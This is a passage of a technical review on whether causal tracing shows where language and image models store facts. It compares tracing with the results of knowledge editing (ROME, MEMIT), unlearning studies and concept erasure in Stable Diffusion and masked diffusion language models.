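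The result was similar in GPT-2 XL and on a second dataset. It also held for the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers, where a link between location and editing should have been easiest to find. Setting activations to zero, which tests necessity instead of sufficiency, did not predict edit success any better.

### How one layer can override the others

An edit can change a model's answer even at a layer that didn't store the fact, because each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running total. Suppose ten MLPs each add one unit of evidence for "physics" after Pierre Curie's name. If we edit some other layer so that it adds fifteen units for "medicine", the model answers "medicine". The ten original contributions are still there, and the edit would have worked equally well if ten other layers had stored the fact.

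Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit to one layer can override information that five or ten others have built up, and they summarise the idea as "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They also give a reason to doubt this explanation. Rearranging a transformer's layers usually does serious damage, so it should matter where information enters.

Later work supports the idea of an override. Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, measured what each layer of GPT-2 XL contributed to the answer before and after ROME edits. The edited MLP's contribution rose about 35-fold. Later attention layers responded strongly to this signal, while later MLPs behaved much as before.

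Holmov and colleagues then trained a single mask, which sets chosen weights in the edited layer to zero, and applied it to edits of many different facts. Removing 10% of the layer's weights made GPT-2 XL prefer the old answer again for 82% of the edits not used to train the mask. Across ROME and MEMIT on three models, the figure ranged from 68% to 82%. Because the mask only deletes weights, it can only bring back a fact that the network still contains. However, the training and test edits covered the same ten relations and a fairly small set of true answers, so some of the recovery could come from the mask learning to favour common answers. Even so, the results are good evidence that these edits mostly suppress the old fact.

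All of these studies had to estimate where the model stored a fact. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, avoided this by choosing the location themselves. They continued training two language models on a mixture of ordinary text and the personal details of invented people. Training on ordinary text could change any weight, but training on each group of people could change only that group's own 5%, chosen at random from most of the network's weights. The researchers then tried to make the models forget some of the people, and checked whether the forgetting methods had changed the weights assigned to those people.

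One leading method, SimNPO, removed email addresses from the smaller model almost as well as a method given the locations of the weights that stored them. But SimNPO's precision in finding those weights was 0.515, and choosing weights at random would score 0.5. An intervention can therefore remove nearly all sign of a fact from a model's answers without singling out the weights that store it. The test is hard, because ordinary training would not scatter a fact over random individual weights, and a method might find the right layer more easily than the right 5% of weights. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, similarly concluded from models with ordinary training that successful forgetting does not depend on changing one particular set of weights.

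A working edit is therefore evidence that the edited layer can influence the answer. Tracing may still reveal something else. Hase and colleagues think it shows where a model's activations carry a fact, which need not be the best place to change that fact.

### Do precise edits count for more?

Defenders of ROME can object that this treats all edits alike. After a crude override, the model would repeat "medicine" in one sentence but fail on a paraphrase, or it would say that Millikan worked in medicine too. ROME avoided both problems in the Curie example and generally kept them small. An edit that carries over to new wordings without affecting similar subjects seems to have found the right entry in the memory.

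This is a good argument against the crudest kind of override, but both kinds of precision have simpler explanations. ROME leaves Millikan unaffected because its update responds to whatever distinguishes Curie's vector from the vectors the layer usually receives. Any layer that receives a distinctive vector for Curie can be edited this way, even if its weights contained nothing about him before the edit.

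Getting an edit to carry over to paraphrases is also easier than it sounds. In GPT-2 XL, each token's representation depends only on that token and earlier ones, and the paraphrases in CounterFact keep the subject's name unchanged. Changing the words after "Pierre Curie" therefore cannot affect the vector that triggers the edit. Changing the words before the name can, but ROME accounts for this by averaging the vector over random openings. The edit doesn't carry over when the fact is stated in reverse. Meng and colleagues report that "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" require two separate edits.

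The table above also counts against the objection. If precise edits showed where knowledge was stored, tracing should at least have predicted which edits would be precise, but it hardly predicted success on paraphrases or on similar subjects.

Edits that last are better evidence of where knowledge was stored. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) looked for the layers where a model retrieves a fact, rather than using tracing to find the layers with the largest effect on its answer. For facts about athletes, they trained simple classifiers to read each athlete's sport from the activations, and chose the MLPs at the layers where the classifiers' accuracy rose sharply. They then fine-tuned only those MLPs in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Compared with edits to the same number of parameters at sites chosen by tracing, their edits held up better in multiple-choice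 questions, and the models relearned the old answers more slowly. Editing at the traced sites was often no better than fine-tuning the whole model.

Boglioni and colleagues found the same advantage when the locations were known. When they tried to recover the forgotten email addresses, they recovered the fewest after the method that changed only the correct weights. But SimNPO did equally well for phone and driver's licence numbers, so missing the correct weights does not always leave the data easier to recover. *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (2025) reports that existing forgetting methods barely change the weight vectors that encode a concept, while deleting those vectors removes the knowledge.

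So the objection is partly right. If edits of equal size at two sites have the same immediate effect, but only one edit still works with new question formats and after further training, the site of that edit is more likely to hold the fact. This isn't proof, because a layer that every route to the answer passes through would also support durable edits, even if it only supplied later layers with what they needed to find the fact.

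### Do MLPs or attention layers hold the facts?

Garcia and colleagues cite studies that interpret and edit MLPs, and treat them as strong evidence that language models store facts there. The edits now count for less as evidence, but one of Meng and colleagues' tracing experiments is more informative. When they restored the subject's vector at a low layer but held the later MLPs at their damaged outputs, the restored vector lost most of its effect. Holding attention at its damaged outputs instead made no comparable difference. The low layers had therefore not yet produced the answer, and the middle MLPs had to process the subject's vector to produce it. This doesn't rule out storage elsewhere, but the result would be different if the middle MLPs only relayed a finished answer.

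The pattern does not hold in every model. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) found that recall in models based on Alibaba's Qwen is concentrated in early attention layers. *Balancing Knowledge Updates* (2025) traced facts in Qwen2.5-7B to both the middle MLPs and the first five attention layers.

In *Memory Retrieval in Transformers* (January 2026), Dinh, Ding and colleagues made a broader claim for attention. They took pairs of prompts with the same number of tokens but different answers, and replaced the attention keys, values or both in one prompt's run with those from the other's. Replacing only the values made models give the other prompt's answer in about 50% to 90% of cases, depending on the model. Replacing both made them give it every time. When only the keys were replaced, the models gave the right answer in just 30% to 40% of cases, but they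 did not switch to the other prompt's answer.

They conclude that keys index memories and values store their content. This fits what happens within a prompt, but it doesn't show that the facts are stored in the attention weights. A layer's values depend on the outputs of all earlier layers, including their MLPs. If an earlier MLP has already added Curie's profession to the vector at his name, the values computed from that vector will contain the profession. Copying those values into another run then transfers the fact, regardless of which weights store it.

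In GPT-style models, the MLPs probably hold most of the link between a subject and its attributes, while attention selects the attribute and carries it to the end of the sentence. In Qwen models, early attention seems to do more of the lookup. Nichani and colleagues' small transformers could store the same facts in either MLPs or attention, so the roles of the two could plausibly differ between large models.

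### Language models that work by denoising

Differences between GPT and Stable Diffusion might come from the way they generate. Masked diffusion language models help test this because they produce text by denoising, starting with a row of blanks and filling in a few at a time. Every token can draw on every other. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, compared two such models, LLaDA and Dream, with ordinary language models of similar size and depth.

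Tracing pointed to the early-to-middle MLPs at the subject's last token in all four models. The peaks were weaker in the diffusion models, even when the researchers compared facts that both kinds of model answered with equal confidence, so recall seems to be more spread out in those models. Dream began as a copy of Qwen2.5 and might have inherited the location. LLaDA was trained from scratch, so it is better evidence that learning to denoise doesn't by itself move facts elsewhere.

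Park and Jo then edited 500 facts at once with MEMIT. The best layers only partly overlapped with those that tracing had identified, so they chose the layers by trying them. Edits worked well when the new answer was a single token but got much worse as it grew longer, far more so than in the ordinary models. For a two-token answer such as "Inter Miami", they had computed the edit with both places blank, but during generation the model fills one place first and then has to complete a half-finished answer. Including half-finished answers in the calculation restored much of the lost performance.

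Here the edit was made at the right location but failed because of how the model reached its answer. A similar problem could distort comparisons between layers in image models. TIME and UCE edit matrices that receive the same text vectors at every denoising step, so their edits have the same direct effect throughout. An edit to a convolution or self-attention layer has to work on pure noise, a rough outline and a nearly finished picture. Cross-attention may therefore be easier to edit than other layers even if it doesn't store more knowledge.

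### From facts to pictures

The architecture of image models gives better reasons than denoising to expect them to store knowledge differently from language models. In a language model, every MLP can receive a vector for Pierre Curie. The fully connected layers in Stable Diffusion's U-Net receive only image features, so Van Gogh's name has to pass through the text encoder and cross-attention before it can affect them. The first link from the name must therefore be in the text encoder or cross-attention, but how later layers respond could also be knowledge. Joint-attention models such as Stable Diffusion 3 also process text tokens inside the denoiser, so results from language models may apply to them more directly.

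The outputs also differ. A language model that switches from "physics" to "medicine" selects another word from its vocabulary, whereas an image model has to produce a painter's style across thousands of positions. A single association is unlikely to contain all the information needed to do that.

An edit may override knowledge held elsewhere, which could explain why tracing and editing disagree in both parts of Stable Diffusion. Arad and colleagues edited MLPs in the text encoder that tracing had not singled out, and TIME and UCE edit cross-attention layers that mostly failed the tracing test.

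Several methods have erased objects from Stable Diffusion by changing different parts of it. UCE edited the keys and values of cross-attention, and Sun and colleagues edited only the keys. Nguyen and colleagues deleted weights in the fully connected layers, while ESD-u trained the U-Net's layers outside cross-attention. If every successful erasure showed where a concept was stored, the English springer would be stored in all of these places. These can't be independent copies, because the model could still draw the dog from the others after one was erased. The concept more likely depends on several of these parts working in sequence.

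Finding which weights are most effective to change doesn't show where knowledge is stored either. *Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models by Unlearning Synthesized Images* (2024) tries to identify the training images behind a generated picture by making the model unlearn that picture. The method worked best when it changed only the cross-attention keys and values, rather than all the weights. Cross-attention is therefore a good place to intervene selectively, but we would expect that of a control site even if the pictures were stored elsewhere.

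Researchers have often recovered concepts that earlier papers reported as erased, which suggests that the edits suppressed the concepts more often than they deleted them.

Two of the experiments on language models could be repeated on image models. Basu and colleagues compared tracing and editing across whole groups of concepts, much as Meng and colleagues had done with facts. Researchers could instead follow Hase and colleagues by tracing a hundred artists one at a time, editing each at every layer, and checking whether the layers that restore an artist's style are also the best ones for changing it. They could also follow Boglioni and colleagues by training only the convolutions of Stable Diffusion on an invented style. If UCE could then erase the style by editing cross-attention, it would have done so without changing any of the weights that had learned it.
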